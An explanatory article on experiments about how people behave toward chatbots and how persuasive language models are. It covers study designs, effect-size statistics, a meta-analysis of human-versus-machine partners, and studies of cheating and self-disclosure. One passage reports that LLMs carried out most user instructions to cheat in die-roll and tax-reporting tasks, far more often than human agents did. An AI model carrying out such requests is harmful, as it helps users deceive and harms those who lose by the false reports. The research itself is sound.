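# Experiments on how people behave toward chatbots and how persuasive language models are

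## How does an experiment with a chatbot work?

Experiments with chatbots are randomised studies in which people converse with a computer program while researchers measure how they behave toward it or how much it influences them. Researchers use two basic designs. A partner study tests whether people act differently because the other party is a machine. All participants do the same task, some with a human partner and some with a machine. A persuasion study tests whether talking with a chatbot influences people. Some participants talk with a chatbot that argues for a position and others with one that does not, and the researchers compare their opinions or actions afterwards.

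Most chatbots now run on a large language model (LLM), a program that produces text in reply to text. The model first learns to predict how a passage continues by training on very large amounts of general text. Further training, called post-training, shapes how it behaves, for instance whether it answers politely or refuses certain requests. Whoever deploys the model can then add a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message and that the user usually does not see.

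Experimenters rely heavily on the system prompt because it can make the same model argue for a position with one group of participants and act as an ordinary assistant with another. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) used it to make an assistant argue against each user's own view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone. A comparison group used the assistant with its system prompt unmodified.

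### Origins

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built the first chatbot in the mid-1960s. The program, described in *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966), scanned each typed sentence for keywords and chose the one with the highest rank. It then used a template attached to that keyword to split the sentence and fitted the pieces into a stock reply. For example, in "It seems that you hate me", the program found "you" followed by "me", kept only the word between them and replied "What makes you think I hate you". If it found no keyword, it printed an empty remark such as "Please go on" or returned to something the user had typed earlier.

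ELIZA's best-known set of rules imitated a psychotherapist, because a therapist can answer a patient's mention of a boat ride with "Tell me about boats" without seeming ignorant. The patient assumes the question has a purpose. Users likewise read understanding into ELIZA's replies, and Weizenbaum reported that some subjects were very hard to convince that it was not human. He also outlined most of a partner study. He suggested experiments in which subjects would believe that a person was typing the replies in another room, and wondered what they would believe about the machine if they knew it was one.

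In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves, communication researchers at Stanford University, ran an experiment that became the standard example. A computer with a recorded voice tutored people, tested them and then praised its own performance. Participants then answered 21 questions about how well it had done, a third of them on the same computer, a third on a different computer across the room and a third on paper. Those who answered on the computer that had taught them rated it higher than the others did. The participants were experienced computer users, and they denied having been polite to it.

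Nass and colleagues (1996) grouped such studies under the name "Computers Are Social Actors", the idea that people also apply to computers the social rules they follow with each other. Nass and Reeves (1997), in *Social and Natural Interfaces*, went further and wrote that all people expect computers to obey a wide range of social rules. The politeness experiment showed that people applied a social rule to a machine, but because it had no human partner, it could not show whether they would have applied the rule more strongly to a person.

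Research on persuasion has a separate, older history. By the 1950s it had produced two conflicting bodies of evidence. Experimenters who showed people a message often found that opinions changed considerably. Survey researchers, who asked people what they had seen or heard and what they thought, found that mass communication affected few of them. The Yale psychologist Carl Hovland argued in *Reconciling conflicting results derived from experimental and survey studies of attitude change* (1959) that both findings could be correct because the two methods observed different situations. In an experiment, everyone assigned to a message receives it. Outside the laboratory, people choose what they read and watch, often pick what they already agree with, and talk it over with friends and family.

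For decades no program could sustain an argument on an open-ended subject, so experimenters used fixed messages, scripted replies or a hidden person typing the replies. LLMs removed that limit. They also made such studies relevant to daily life, since hundreds of millions of people talk with general-purpose chatbots every week, according to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). LLMs also made very large experiments possible. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 people in the United Kingdom talk with 19 LLMs about 707 political issues, which no team of human persuaders could have done.

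### A persuasion study from start to finish

Most persuasion studies are survey experiments, in which participants, who are usually paid, complete a questionnaire that randomly assigns them to different treatments. The three studies by Hackenburg and colleagues follow the usual order of steps closely enough to serve as an example.

The researchers recruited adults through Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in research. Applicants had to pass a short writing test because the study needed people who were able and willing to type sentences in a conversation. They then read a consent form, which told them they might talk with an AI model, and they gave some facts about themselves. Each participant received one political issue, chosen at random. They rated their agreement with three statements about it on scales from 0 to 100 and explained their view in their own words.

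Participants were then randomly assigned to a persuasive chatbot or to the control group. The model each participant talked to, and which of eight persuasive strategies it was instructed to use, were also chosen at random. One strategy was to offer plenty of facts and evidence, another was to tell stories, and the simplest was just to be as persuasive as possible. Randomisation makes the groups alike on average in everything that might affect the result, including things nobody thought to measure, such as stubbornness or an argument that morning. If the groups differ afterwards by more than chance would produce, the treatment caused the difference.

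Participants then started the live chat, in which they had to write at least two messages and could write up to ten. They would have been paid even if they had stopped after two, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. Immediately afterwards, they rated the same three statements again, answered questions about the conversation and read an explanation of the study.

The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average opinions at this second rating. The change from the treated people's own first answers would include shifts that have other causes. People who are asked the same thing twice may answer differently because they have thought about it in the meantime or because they clicked carelessly the first time. The control group's answers shift for those reasons too, so subtracting its average removes those shifts.

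The control group's activity between the two ratings varies by study. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the treated participants with people who had no persuasive conversation. Velez and colleagues had their control group chat with a chatbot about an unrelated topic, impressions of autumn. Both of their groups therefore spent time typing to a chatbot, and the conversations differed only in subject and in whether the chatbot tried to persuade.

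A follow-up shows whether an effect lasts. Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants in their first study the opinion questions again after a month. A follow-up depends on people returning, and any experiment is weaker if more people leave one group than another, because the groups are then no longer alike. In these studies, between 2 and 4 percent of participants left after being assigned to a group. The researchers reran the analysis assuming that everyone who left had kept their original opinion, and the main results held.

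These experiments measure what happens once a persuasive conversation takes place. A field experiment, by contrast, randomises people while they go about an ordinary activity. Velez and colleagues built a working assistant, let people use it for four weeks, and then divided them into groups for another eight weeks, during which users largely chose their own topics. They ended with a conventional survey experiment so that they could make Hovland's comparison between methods within one study, on the same issue and in the same population.

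### A partner study from start to finish

A partner study often borrows a task from economics. In the dictator game, for example, the participant receives some money and decides how much of it to give to a partner, who has no say. The researchers tell half the participants, chosen at random, that the partner is another person and the other half that it is a computer program. The sum, the rules and the screen are the same for both groups. They then compare the average gift in the two groups, and usually also ask participants how likeable, competent or trustworthy they found the partner. In other partner studies, the participant and the partner solve a problem together, negotiate or just talk.

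Participants may be wrong about whether their partner is a person or a program. Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025) reviewed 162 studies of this kind in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* and found several arrangements. Some researchers use a program that runs on its own. Others use a "Wizard-of-Oz" set-up, in which a hidden person operates the supposed machine. The human partner may be a member of the research team, or a "pseudo-human", a program that participants believe is a person. In some studies there is no partner, and participants read a short scenario and say how they would respond.

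These choices determine what a difference between the groups means. If the same program plays both parts and only the description changes, any difference comes from what participants believe about their partner. If a real person plays the human, the difference also reflects anything the person does that the program doesn't, such as typing slowly or making a joke. Participants would also treat a machine worse because it was worse at the task, so Zhou and colleagues included only studies whose human and machine partners performed the task equally well.

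Theories of how people behave toward machines predict different outcomes. According to the Computers Are Social Actors view, a few human-like cues are enough for people to respond to a machine as they would to a person. The Threshold Model of Social Influence predicts that when two partners behave equally realistically, people's deliberate responses are stronger toward the one they believe is human, while their automatic reactions are the same toward both. Researchers cannot distinguish between these theories by recording only one kind of response, and the pooled evidence differs by kind of response.

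### What the numbers mean

Suppose 400 people talk with a chatbot that argues for free bus travel (the treated group), and 400 others talk with it about gardening (the control group). Afterwards, average support for free buses is 58 out of 100 in the treated group and 50 in the control group. The persuasive effect is 58 − 50 = 8 points.

Whether 8 points is a lot depends partly on how much people differed to begin with. The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely answers are spread around their average. If the SD is 25 points here, the effect is 8 / 25 = 0.32 SD. Dividing by the SD expresses results from different scales in a common unit, but the result depends on who took part. If the researchers had recruited only people with similar opinions, with an SD of 16 points, the same 8-point shift would be 0.5 SD.

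Many studies report effects in percentage points (pp), which can mean two things. When people answer on a scale from 0 to 100, an effect of 8 pp means that the average answer moved by 8 units, not that eight people in a hundred changed sides. For a yes-or-no outcome, such as a vote or a donation, it means eight more people in every hundred.

Velez and colleagues expressed one result in several of these units. One openly persuasive conversation moved opinion on basic income by 0.36 SD, or 0.49 points on their five-point scale. They also treated one of their questions as a ballot, counting supporters as votes in favour and everyone else as votes against. By that measure, the same conversation moved 21 in every 100 votes toward the side the chatbot had argued. A small average shift in opinion can change a large share of votes if many people start close to the point that divides the two sides.

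Any such figure also contains luck, since a different draw of participants would have given a somewhat different answer. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. Researchers compute it by a method that, over many repetitions of the experiment, would capture the true effect 95 times in 100. In the bus example:

standard error = 25 × √(1/400 + 1/400) ≈ 1.8 points

95% interval = 8 ± 1.96 × 1.8, or about 4.5 to 11.5 points

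With only 50 people in each group, the standard error would be 5 points and the interval would run from −1.8 to 17.8. That range includes both zero and very large effects, so the experiment could not rule out either. A result of "no significant difference" in a small study often means only that the study had too few people to distinguish no effect from a very large one.

Much of the spread in final ratings comes from differences between people that existed before the experiment, and researchers can use the first opinion rating to remove that part statistically. If the first and second ratings correlate at 0.8, the unexplained spread in the example falls from 25 points to 15, and with 400 people in each group the interval narrows to roughly 5.9 to 10.1.

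Preregistration guards against selective reporting. If a researcher makes 20 independent comparisons where no true effect exists, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. Reporting only the striking comparison would mislead readers even if the data were real. A preregistered study has a public plan, dated before the data were collected or analysed, so readers can tell which tests the researchers planned and which they added later. Hackenburg and colleagues filed such plans and marked which of their analyses departed from them. Velez and colleagues did the same, and labelled the imaginary ballot as a later addition.

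A meta-analysis pools many studies statistically. The need for it is plain from the size of the typical partner study: those in the review by Zhou and colleagues had 164 participants on average. Split evenly into two groups, that many people give a confidence interval of about 0.3 SD on either side of the estimate, too wide to detect a small effect reliably. To combine such studies, the reviewers converted their results into Hedges' g, which is the difference between two groups in standard deviations with a correction for small samples:

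g ≈ (difference between the averages / SD) × (1 − 3 / (4N − 9))

Here N is the total number of participants, and the SD is pooled from both groups. With the 800 people in the bus example, g still rounds to 0.32 after the correction. With 20 people, it would fall to 0.31. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large, but these labels are a poor guide to practical importance, since a small shift can decide a close election.

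Zhou and colleagues started from 11,456 records and ended with 468 measured effects from 146 studies. They sorted the effects into 23 kinds of response, such as trust or generosity, and pooled each kind separately, giving more weight to precise studies and allowing the true effect to vary from one study to another. They also estimated how much it varied. For relational qualities such as rapport and empathy, about 92 percent of the variation between results reflected real differences among the studies rather than chance. One source of those differences was the method. Machines scored far below people in studies where participants only imagined the encounter (g = −0.71), but the difference was indistinguishable from zero in studies where participants actually dealt with a partner (g = 0.08). The overall average of −0.16 describes neither group of studies well.

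## Are people less generous and less honest toward a machine than toward a person?

People give less money to a machine than to a person, and feel less bound by moral standards toward it. But on average they trust it, coordinate with it and play strategic games against it much as they would a person. Zhou and colleagues found this by pooling results separately for each of 23 kinds of response.

The studies they pooled appeared between 2003 and 2024. The machines included robots and animated characters as well as chatbots, and most ran on fixed rules or older machine learning, or were controlled by a hidden person. The reviewers found some studies of generative AI, the family of systems that includes LLMs, but none met their criteria. Their estimates therefore describe how people treated machines before LLMs. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 have begun to test whether the split still holds.

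### What the pooled studies measured

The table gives the main estimates. A negative g means that people gave, felt or credited less when the partner was a machine.

| Response | What a study might record | Hedges' g (95% interval) | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial behaviour | Money given away in a dictator game | −0.65 (−0.82 to −0.48) | 9 |
| Moral engagement | Moral acts and intentions, feelings of guilt | −0.38 (−0.48 to −0.27) | 8 |
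| Agency | How far the partner seems to act on purpose | −0.71 (−1.16 to −0.25) | 11 |
| Responsibility | Credit or blame for an outcome | −0.51 (−0.72 to −0.30) | 12 |
| Perceived competence | Ratings of intelligence and effectiveness | −0.46 (−0.61 to −0.30) | 23 |
| Perceived likeability | Ratings of warmth and friendliness | −0.35 (−0.54 to −0.16) | 28 |
| Behavioural trust | Taking a risk that depends on the partner | −0.02 (−0.16 to 0.12) | 18 |
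| Social alignment | Taking advice, falling into step, keeping a distance | 0.00 (−0.10 to 0.09) | 22 |
| Strategic economic behaviour | Choices in games where each player's payoff depends on both | −0.09 (−0.18 to 0.01) | 13 |
| Task performance | Accuracy or speed | 0.01 (−0.10 to 0.12) | 23 |

For example, if people dividing £10 in a dictator game gave another person £4 on average, with a standard deviation of £2, an effect of −0.65 would mean that they gave a machine £1.30 less on average, or £2.70. If the gifts followed a bell curve, about 74 percent of the people paired with a human would give more than the average gift to a machine.

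In a dictator game, the participant gets nothing back, so the gift reflects concern for the partner or for fairness. In a trust game, the participant can send money to a partner, the experimenter multiplies it, and the partner decides how much to return. Sending money can be profitable, so even a participant who doesn't care about the partner has a reason to do it. A person who gives a machine little in the dictator game can therefore still trust it with money in the trust game.

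The evidence is firmer for some rows than for others. Only nine studies measured prosocial behaviour, though their results agreed closely. The trust studies disagreed much more. About 61 percent of the variation between their results reflected real differences rather than chance, so people may trust machines more in some situations and less in others even though the average is near zero. The reviewers calculated that the data on behavioural trust were about 13 times more probable if there was no difference than if there was some difference. For strategic play the ratio was only about four, and the interval is consistent with a small shortfall toward machines. People disclosed about as much about themselves to machines as to other people (g = 0.03).

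Machines' lower competence ratings are surprising at first, because the reviewers had selected studies in which both partners performed equally well. Appearance seems to explain part of the gap. In studies where the two partners looked different, the gap was −0.61 for perceived competence and −0.54 for likeability. Where they looked the same, the competence gap was −0.17, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the likeability gap was −0.06. These comparisons are between different studies, which may also have differed in other ways. In one setting, where the two sides were opponents, people were more satisfied with the interaction if the opponent was a machine (g = 0.49).

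### Three explanations

The Computers Are Social Actors view implies that none of these gaps should exist. Its boldest form is the "media equation" of Reeves and Nass (1996), which holds that people's dealings with computers and television are fundamentally social, like those in real life. The results for trust and social alignment fit this claim, but those for giving, guilt and responsibility do not, because people in those studies treated the machine worse than a person even though it behaved in a human-like way.

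A weaker version of the view remains plausible: human-like cues make people more considerate toward a chatbot, but not as considerate as they would be toward a person. In *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), 244 people labelled pictures together with a chatbot. The chatbot labelled the first 12 pictures correctly and the last eight wrongly, then apologised and explained its mistakes. Participants offered it more emotional support if it had a human-like identity, expressed emotion or used non-verbal cues. The first two cues worked partly by increasing empathy. However, every participant worked with a chatbot, so the experiment did not measure how much support a person would have received.

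The effect of a cue may also wear off. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the original experiment behind the theory and found that people no longer treated desktop computers as if they were human. She suggested that the theory may hold only for new technology. If so, experiments on people's first encounters with chatbots may overstate how socially people will treat chatbots in ten years.

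According to the Threshold Model of Social Influence, people's deliberate responses to a partner depend on whether they believe the partner is human, but their automatic responses do not. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) told some participants that their interviewer was a person and others that it was a computer. The interviewer behaved the same way in both cases, but participants made more effort to engage or appease it when they thought it was human. The pooled results partly fit the model. Giving money is deliberate and showed a large gap between human and machine partners. Matching a partner's behaviour is largely automatic, and the category that includes it showed no gap. But deciding whether to risk money on a partner is as deliberate as deciding whether to give some away, and on average people risked as much on machines as on humans.

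Zhou and colleagues proposed a different distinction, between instrumental value, which is something's value as a means to what people want, and intrinsic value, which is its value for its own sake. In their account, people grant a capable machine as much instrumental value as a person but less intrinsic value, which explains why they may trust it as much as a person but give it less. Zhou and colleagues also pointed to Cyberball, a computer game of catch in which some players leave another out. People threw the ball more often to an excluded machine to make up for it, though less so than for an excluded person, which suggests that people give machines some intrinsic value.

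The reviewers formed this account after seeing the results, so the same results cannot test it. An experiment by Karpus and colleagues (2021) comes closer to testing it. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) reports that people in that experiment expected an AI partner to cooperate as much as a human would, but cooperated with it less and felt less guilty about exploiting it. Low concern for the partner can explain this behaviour, but low expectations cannot.

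A participant paired with a machine may also keep the whole £10 on the reasoning that a program has no use for money. To separate this reasoning from indifference toward machines, researchers need a game in which a machine decides but a person receives the money.

### When an LLM decides for someone else

In the main online experiment of *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025), 2,905 participants played five standard two-player games for money. In every pair, ChatGPT could decide for one player, who still received the payoff. In most versions of the experiment, the other player made two decisions, one in case the partner decided personally and one in case ChatGPT did.

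People treated the partner worse in all five games when ChatGPT decided:

| Game and decision | Partner decides | ChatGPT decides |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game: share who sent money | 74% | 62% |
| Prisoner's dilemma: share who cooperated | 56% | 49% |
| Stag hunt: share who cooperated | 76% | 70% |
| Coordination game: share who picked the most popular option | 69% | 60% |
| Ultimatum game: average offer out of 10 | 4.81 | 4.53 |

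In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the stag hunt, cooperating is the best choice if the other player cooperates. In the coordination game, the players earn more if they pick the same planet from a list of five. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can reject the offer, which leaves both with nothing.

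The fall in offers is about 0.2 SD, much smaller than the pooled gap of 0.65 for prosocial behaviour. A smaller gap would be expected if part of the older one arose because giving money to a program is pointless. The comparison is loose, though, because a proposer in the ultimatum game also has a selfish reason to be fair. The experiment and the meta-analysis conflict on trust. The fall from 74 to 62 percent is about 0.26 SD, which is outside the interval around the pooled average, although individual studies in the pool varied widely.

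The participants' answers afterwards suggest two causes. They considered AI less trustworthy and cooperative than people, and they cared less about equality when AI made the other person's decision. Their low expectations were partly wrong, since ChatGPT cooperated every time in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. But it often returned little in the trust game, so caution was sensible there. Participants couldn't learn either fact because they received no feedback between games.

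Some participants did not know whether their partner or ChatGPT had made the decision. They behaved as if they were dealing with a person, even though they expected many partners to hand the decision to ChatGPT, and partners did so 41 percent of the time. This fits the idea that people change their behaviour when they know the other party is a machine. But the way the questions were asked could also explain the difference. The participants who treated ChatGPT worse had answered for both cases side by side, which may have suggested that their answers ought to differ, while those who did not know who had decided made only one decision. An experiment that told one group it was dealing with a human and another that it was dealing with an LLM would show which explanation is right.

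People may also hold humans and LLMs to different standards. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) covers the dictator and ultimatum games and reports different social norms for humans and for LLMs acting on someone's behalf. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, Niszczota and Gruetzner (2026) found that participants paid to reduce the earnings of people who had relied on an LLM for a task, and punished heavier use more. Participants also punished people who said they had not used an LLM more harshly than people who had actually not used one, which suggests they doubted the denials.

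### When an LLM is the opponent

People also adjust to how clever they think an opponent is. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, had 72 students play a guessing game in groups of three. Each player chose a whole number from 0 to 100, and whoever came closest to two-thirds of the average won. If the average is 50, the target is about 33. But players who see this will choose about 33, which lowers the target to 22, and so on down to zero, the only number at which nobody has a reason to change their choice.

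The students chose 29 on average against other students and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude. The share who chose zero rose from 4 to 15 percent. Of the 11 students who chose zero against the LLMs, six said the models could reason their way to zero, and four expected the models to cooperate by choosing the same number and sharing the prize. Both models, early versions from 2023, chose 50, so any lower number beat them.

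The students always played the LLMs after they played each other, so some of the change could be due to practice. In one session, the matching game against humans was the first game they played, when practice mattered most. Without that session, the difference in averages fell from 6 points to 4.1 and was no longer statistically significant. The experiment is better evidence of what students expected of LLMs than of the size of any change in their play.

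Anwar and Georgalos let people talk to the machine. In their laboratory experiment, conducted between March and June 2026, 234 participants played repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Most knowingly played against GPT-5.2, and the rest played against each other. In each round, players earned 30 points each if both cooperated and 17 each if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 37 and the other earned nothing. After each round, the game had an 80 percent chance of continuing.

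Participants cooperated with the AI in 49 percent of rounds when they couldn't chat with it, 84 percent when they could chat once before each game, and 85 percent when they could chat before every round. The last figure was about 8 percentage points higher than among participants who chatted with another human before every round. That difference was borderline statistically significant overall and had faded by the last three of the seven games. There was no sign that people cooperated less with a machine.

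This result does not contradict the lower cooperation that Dvorak and colleagues observed, because repetition changes what a selfish player should do. Suppose the partner stops cooperating for good after a defection. Defecting once gains 37 − 30 = 7 points but costs 30 − 17 = 13 points in every later round. With an 80 percent chance of continuing, a player can expect four more rounds on average:

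expected loss = 4 × 13 = 52 points, against a gain of 7

So a participant who saw the AI purely as a source of money would still cooperate if the AI did too. The chat may have helped by showing participants that the AI would cooperate. GPT-5.2 opened by cooperating in at least nine out of ten games whether or not it could chat, but participants who had not talked to it could not know this in advance.

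People played differently against an AI than against a human, even with the same opportunity to chat. Anwar and Georgalos estimated that 40 percent of participants matched a human partner's previous move, and that none did so against the AI. The most common strategy against the AI was to cooperate whatever it did, which an estimated 40 percent of participants followed, compared with 15 percent against a human. These estimates are rough because the AI seldom defected, and until a partner defects, someone who always cooperates looks the same as someone who returns cooperation.

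The comparison with humans has weaknesses. Participants had 120 seconds to chat with the AI before each round but only 40 seconds with another person, because the model took time to reply. The AI groups with chat played in Lancaster, while the human pairs and the group without chat played in Birmingham. There was also no group of human pairs without chat, so the experiment cannot show whether the 49 percent was lower than it would have been between people who could not chat.

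### Lying to a machine

Honesty experiments usually give people private information and pay them according to what they report. *Honesty in the Digital Age* (Cohn, Gesche and Maréchal, 2022) reports two such experiments with 848 people. Participants cheated about three times as much when they dealt with a machine as when they dealt with a person. Making the machine more human-like did not reduce cheating, and people inclined to cheat preferred to deal with a machine when they had the choice. The usual explanation is that people worry less about being judged when they lie to a machine.

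Nobody could catch the liars in those experiments. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (Protte and Mir Djawadi, 2025) added a risk of detection. Each of 170 students drew a numbered card and reported the number privately. In each session, one student won €15 times the number they reported, so a 6 was worth €90. Unknown to the students, nearly all the cards showed a 2, so the researchers could tell who had lied. Either the experimenter or a computer program then checked the winner's report under the same rules and could cut the prize if the report was false.

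When the students knew the rules of the check, 48 percent overstated their number to the human and 49 percent to the machine, which was not a significant difference. When the researchers kept the rules hidden, 21 percent of students facing the human reported a 6, compared with 47 percent of those facing the machine. The researchers' own test compared only the size of the lies among students who lied, which is a weak method because the treatment may affect who lies. The percentages reporting a 6 avoid that problem because they include everyone in each group, but the groups had only 43 and 38 students. The program was also a simple algorithm, and people might behave quite differently toward an LLM that questions them about their report.

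### Cheating through a machine

People can also use a machine to lie. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) showed 597 Americans ten die rolls and paid them one cent for every point reported. One group reported the rolls themselves. The others had a simple program do the reporting, and instructed it by writing a rule for each number, choosing a set of example reports for it to learn from, or setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

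About 95 percent of those who reported for themselves were honest. Among those who delegated the report to a machine, the share fell to about 75 percent when they wrote rules for it, 50 percent when they gave it examples and 15 percent when they set a dial. In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and the figures for those who did were almost the same. The researchers argue that someone who writes a rule has to spell out the lie, while someone who turns a dial toward profit can get the machine to lie without explicitly telling it to.

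The 15 percent figure should be read with care because only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, and a participant who moved it a single step counted as a partial cheat. The main findings held when the researchers analysed the reported numbers instead of these categories. But no participant used the dial to instruct a human, so the two studies show that vague instructions encourage cheating, but not that delegating to a machine does. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) reports that delegation instead made behaviour more prosocial in a game where a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss.

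Köbis and colleagues compared humans and machines directly in their third study, in which 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for a human agent and for an LLM. By the participants' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no significant difference between the two agents. In a fourth study, participants earned money and had an agent declare it for a tax that went to the Red Cross. They intended human agents to declare 85.0 percent of their income and machines 82.9 percent. Both differences are far smaller than the threefold gap that Cohn and colleagues found. Although people lie more readily to a machine than to a person, they do not seem to ask a machine to lie much more often.

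The agents themselves differed far more. Human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 percent of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, although refusing cost them money. Four LLMs, all since superseded, carried out about 95 percent of these instructions in the die-roll task and 60 percent in the tax task. A person who asks for the same amount of cheating will therefore get more of it from a machine than from a human. The most effective remedy the researchers tried was an explicit ban on misreporting at the end of the user's instructions, but someone has to write such a ban for each task.

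## Do people write and confide differently when the listener is a chatbot?

People write somewhat more bluntly to chatbots than to other people, and they describe themselves as more analytical if they think an AI will assess them. On average, they reveal about as much about themselves to a chatbot as to a person. Two opposing tendencies may offset each other in that average, because people expect less judgement from a chatbot but also less emotional support.

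### Manners and wording

Companies often train customer-service chatbots on records of customers chatting with human staff, which assumes that customers write the same way to both. Zhang and Yu (2025) tested that assumption in *Mind the Gap* by having an LLM score real customer messages from 1 to 5 on six qualities. Messages to human agents scored 14.5 percent higher for politeness, 5.3 percent higher for grammar and 1.4 percent higher for variety of vocabulary than messages to chatbots. The two sets of messages did not differ significantly in how informative, clear or emotional they were.

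These differences are modest. If messages to the chatbot averaged 3.0 for politeness, messages to human agents would average about 3.4. Zhang and Yu gave only relative differences, citing data privacy, so the actual averages are unknown. They also describe messages to chatbots as shorter, but report no measure of length. A more serious weakness is that customers were not randomly assigned to a chatbot or a human. If they took simple requests to the chatbot and complicated disputes to a person, that alone could explain the differences in how they wrote.

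People also tend to pick up the words of whoever they are talking to. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, measured this habit in tens of thousands of real ChatGPT conversations in eight languages. The measure compares how often a reply contains a type of word just after the partner has used it with how often replies contain it overall:

convergence = P(word in reply, given word in partner's message) − P(word in reply)

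If 30 percent of a user's replies overall contain a word such as "not", but 38 percent of their replies to messages containing such a word do, the score is 0.08. The table gives the English results. Function words are small grammatical words such as "the", "of" and "but".

| Who is replying | Function words | Common nouns |
|---|---|---|
| Users, to ChatGPT | 0.035 | 0.141 |
| People, to each other in everyday conversations | 0.036 | 0.132 |
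| People, to each other in technical-support chats | 0.020 to 0.022 | 0.103 to 0.104 |
| ChatGPT, to its users | 0.068 | 0.442 |

Users adapted to ChatGPT about as much as people adapt to each other, while ChatGPT echoed its users far more. The comparison is loose because the three sets of conversations covered different subjects, and the human ones were all in English. The finding is compatible with Zhang and Yu's results, since a customer can leave out "please" and still repeat the chatbot's name for a product. Echoing is largely unconscious, but people can choose to be polite, so the two results fit the view that people respond to machines and humans in similar ways automatically but not deliberately.

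*I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026), a small study, offers some clues about why people are blunter with chatbots. Ten people, in five pairs, planned one trip with an LLM and another with a human partner. Several said they were more direct and demanding with the LLM, and one said they had "interrogated it more harshly". Another would not have asked a vegetarian partner to look for restaurants that served meat, but had no such worry with the chatbot. One participant thought they had behaved much the same with both.

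Ten people are too few to show how common this is. The paper quotes four participants on being more direct or demanding. If exactly four of ten randomly chosen users felt that way, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all users would run from about 12 to 74 percent. The ten were also not a random sample, because all of them used AI at least once a week. They were asked how their own behaviour had differed, which may have encouraged them to find differences.

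### Fear of judgement and lack of rapport

The best-known evidence that people confide more in machines predates LLMs. In 2014, Gale Lucas and colleagues at the University of Southern California brought 239 adults to a laboratory for a simulated medical intake interview, according to Hatmaker, in *Study shows you're more honest with a virtual doctor*. An animated figure on a screen asked the questions. The researchers led some participants to believe that only a computer was involved and others that a human was too. Participants were more open about their symptoms when they believed no human was observing, USC Today reported. They were also less afraid of disclosing things about themselves. The researchers attributed this to "the sense that no one is observing or judging", in a passage quoted in Pacific Standard's *I'd Never Admit That to My Doctor. But to a Computer?*

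Later evidence does not show that people generally disclose more to machines. Across nine studies, Zhou and colleagues found almost no average difference in self-disclosure (g = 0.03, 95% interval −0.16 to 0.21). The data were about 11 times more probable if there was no difference than if there was one, though the interval still allows a small effect in either direction.

The difference in design may explain why Lucas and colleagues found an effect. All their participants spoke with an animated interviewer, and only their beliefs about whether a person was behind it differed. Those who thought they were alone with a computer believed no one was observing them, but still had a human face and voice to talk to. Someone who talks to a machine instead of a person also avoids an observer, but may lose the warmth that makes people want to keep talking.

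Across three studies in Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, 1,894 people recalled a recent emotional experience and rated what it would be like to share it with an AI and with a human. They expected the human to be more supportive (d = 0.43) but also more judgemental (d = 0.71), where d, like Hedges' g, is a difference in standard deviations. Both expectations helped to predict which partner people chose. Those who chose the AI expected it to be almost as supportive as a human and far less judgemental. Those who chose the human expected a human to be much more supportive than an AI and no more judgemental.

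Fear of judgement may make people disclose more to a machine, and lack of rapport may make them disclose less, so the two effects can cancel out in an average. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the subject. Someone admitting to heavy drinking may mainly want to avoid disapproval, while someone who is grieving may mainly want sympathy. There are too few pooled studies to test this.

Both expectations were partly wrong. In two of the studies, the researchers then randomly assigned participants to discuss the experience by text with either an LLM or a stranger for five minutes. Afterwards, people who had talked to a stranger rated humans as much less judgemental than they had before (d = 1.02), and people who had talked to the LLM rated AI as much more supportive (d = 0.91). An experiment that covers only a first conversation may therefore measure expectations that would change with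 a little experience.

Whether people prefer to confide in a chatbot also depends on who the human alternative is. Between 63 and 76 percent of participants in the three studies preferred the AI to a stranger. In a separate study of ChatGPT use, where the question did not specify a stranger, 82 percent were willing to discuss personal issues with a human and only 25 percent with an AI. Participants could choose both, and many were probably thinking of friends or family. People who would rather tell a chatbot than a stranger about a divorce may still prefer to tell a friend.

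In that study, Shi and colleagues had people talk with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, on topics the researchers assigned at random. Among those assigned personal topics, the share willing to discuss personal issues with an AI rose from 32 to 43 percent, while the share willing to discuss them with a human fell from 83 to 72 percent. Both shares barely changed among those assigned impersonal topics. The analysis covers only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, partly because many missed daily tasks or surveys. It also measured what people said they were willing to do, so they may not have actually confided any less in their friends.

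### Job interviews with an AI

LLMs can now conduct whole interviews by voice. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026), 5 of 15 people interviewed by an LLM said they felt more comfortable or more willing to share because nobody seemed to be watching or evaluating them. This supports Lucas and colleagues' explanation, but only a third of a very small group said so.

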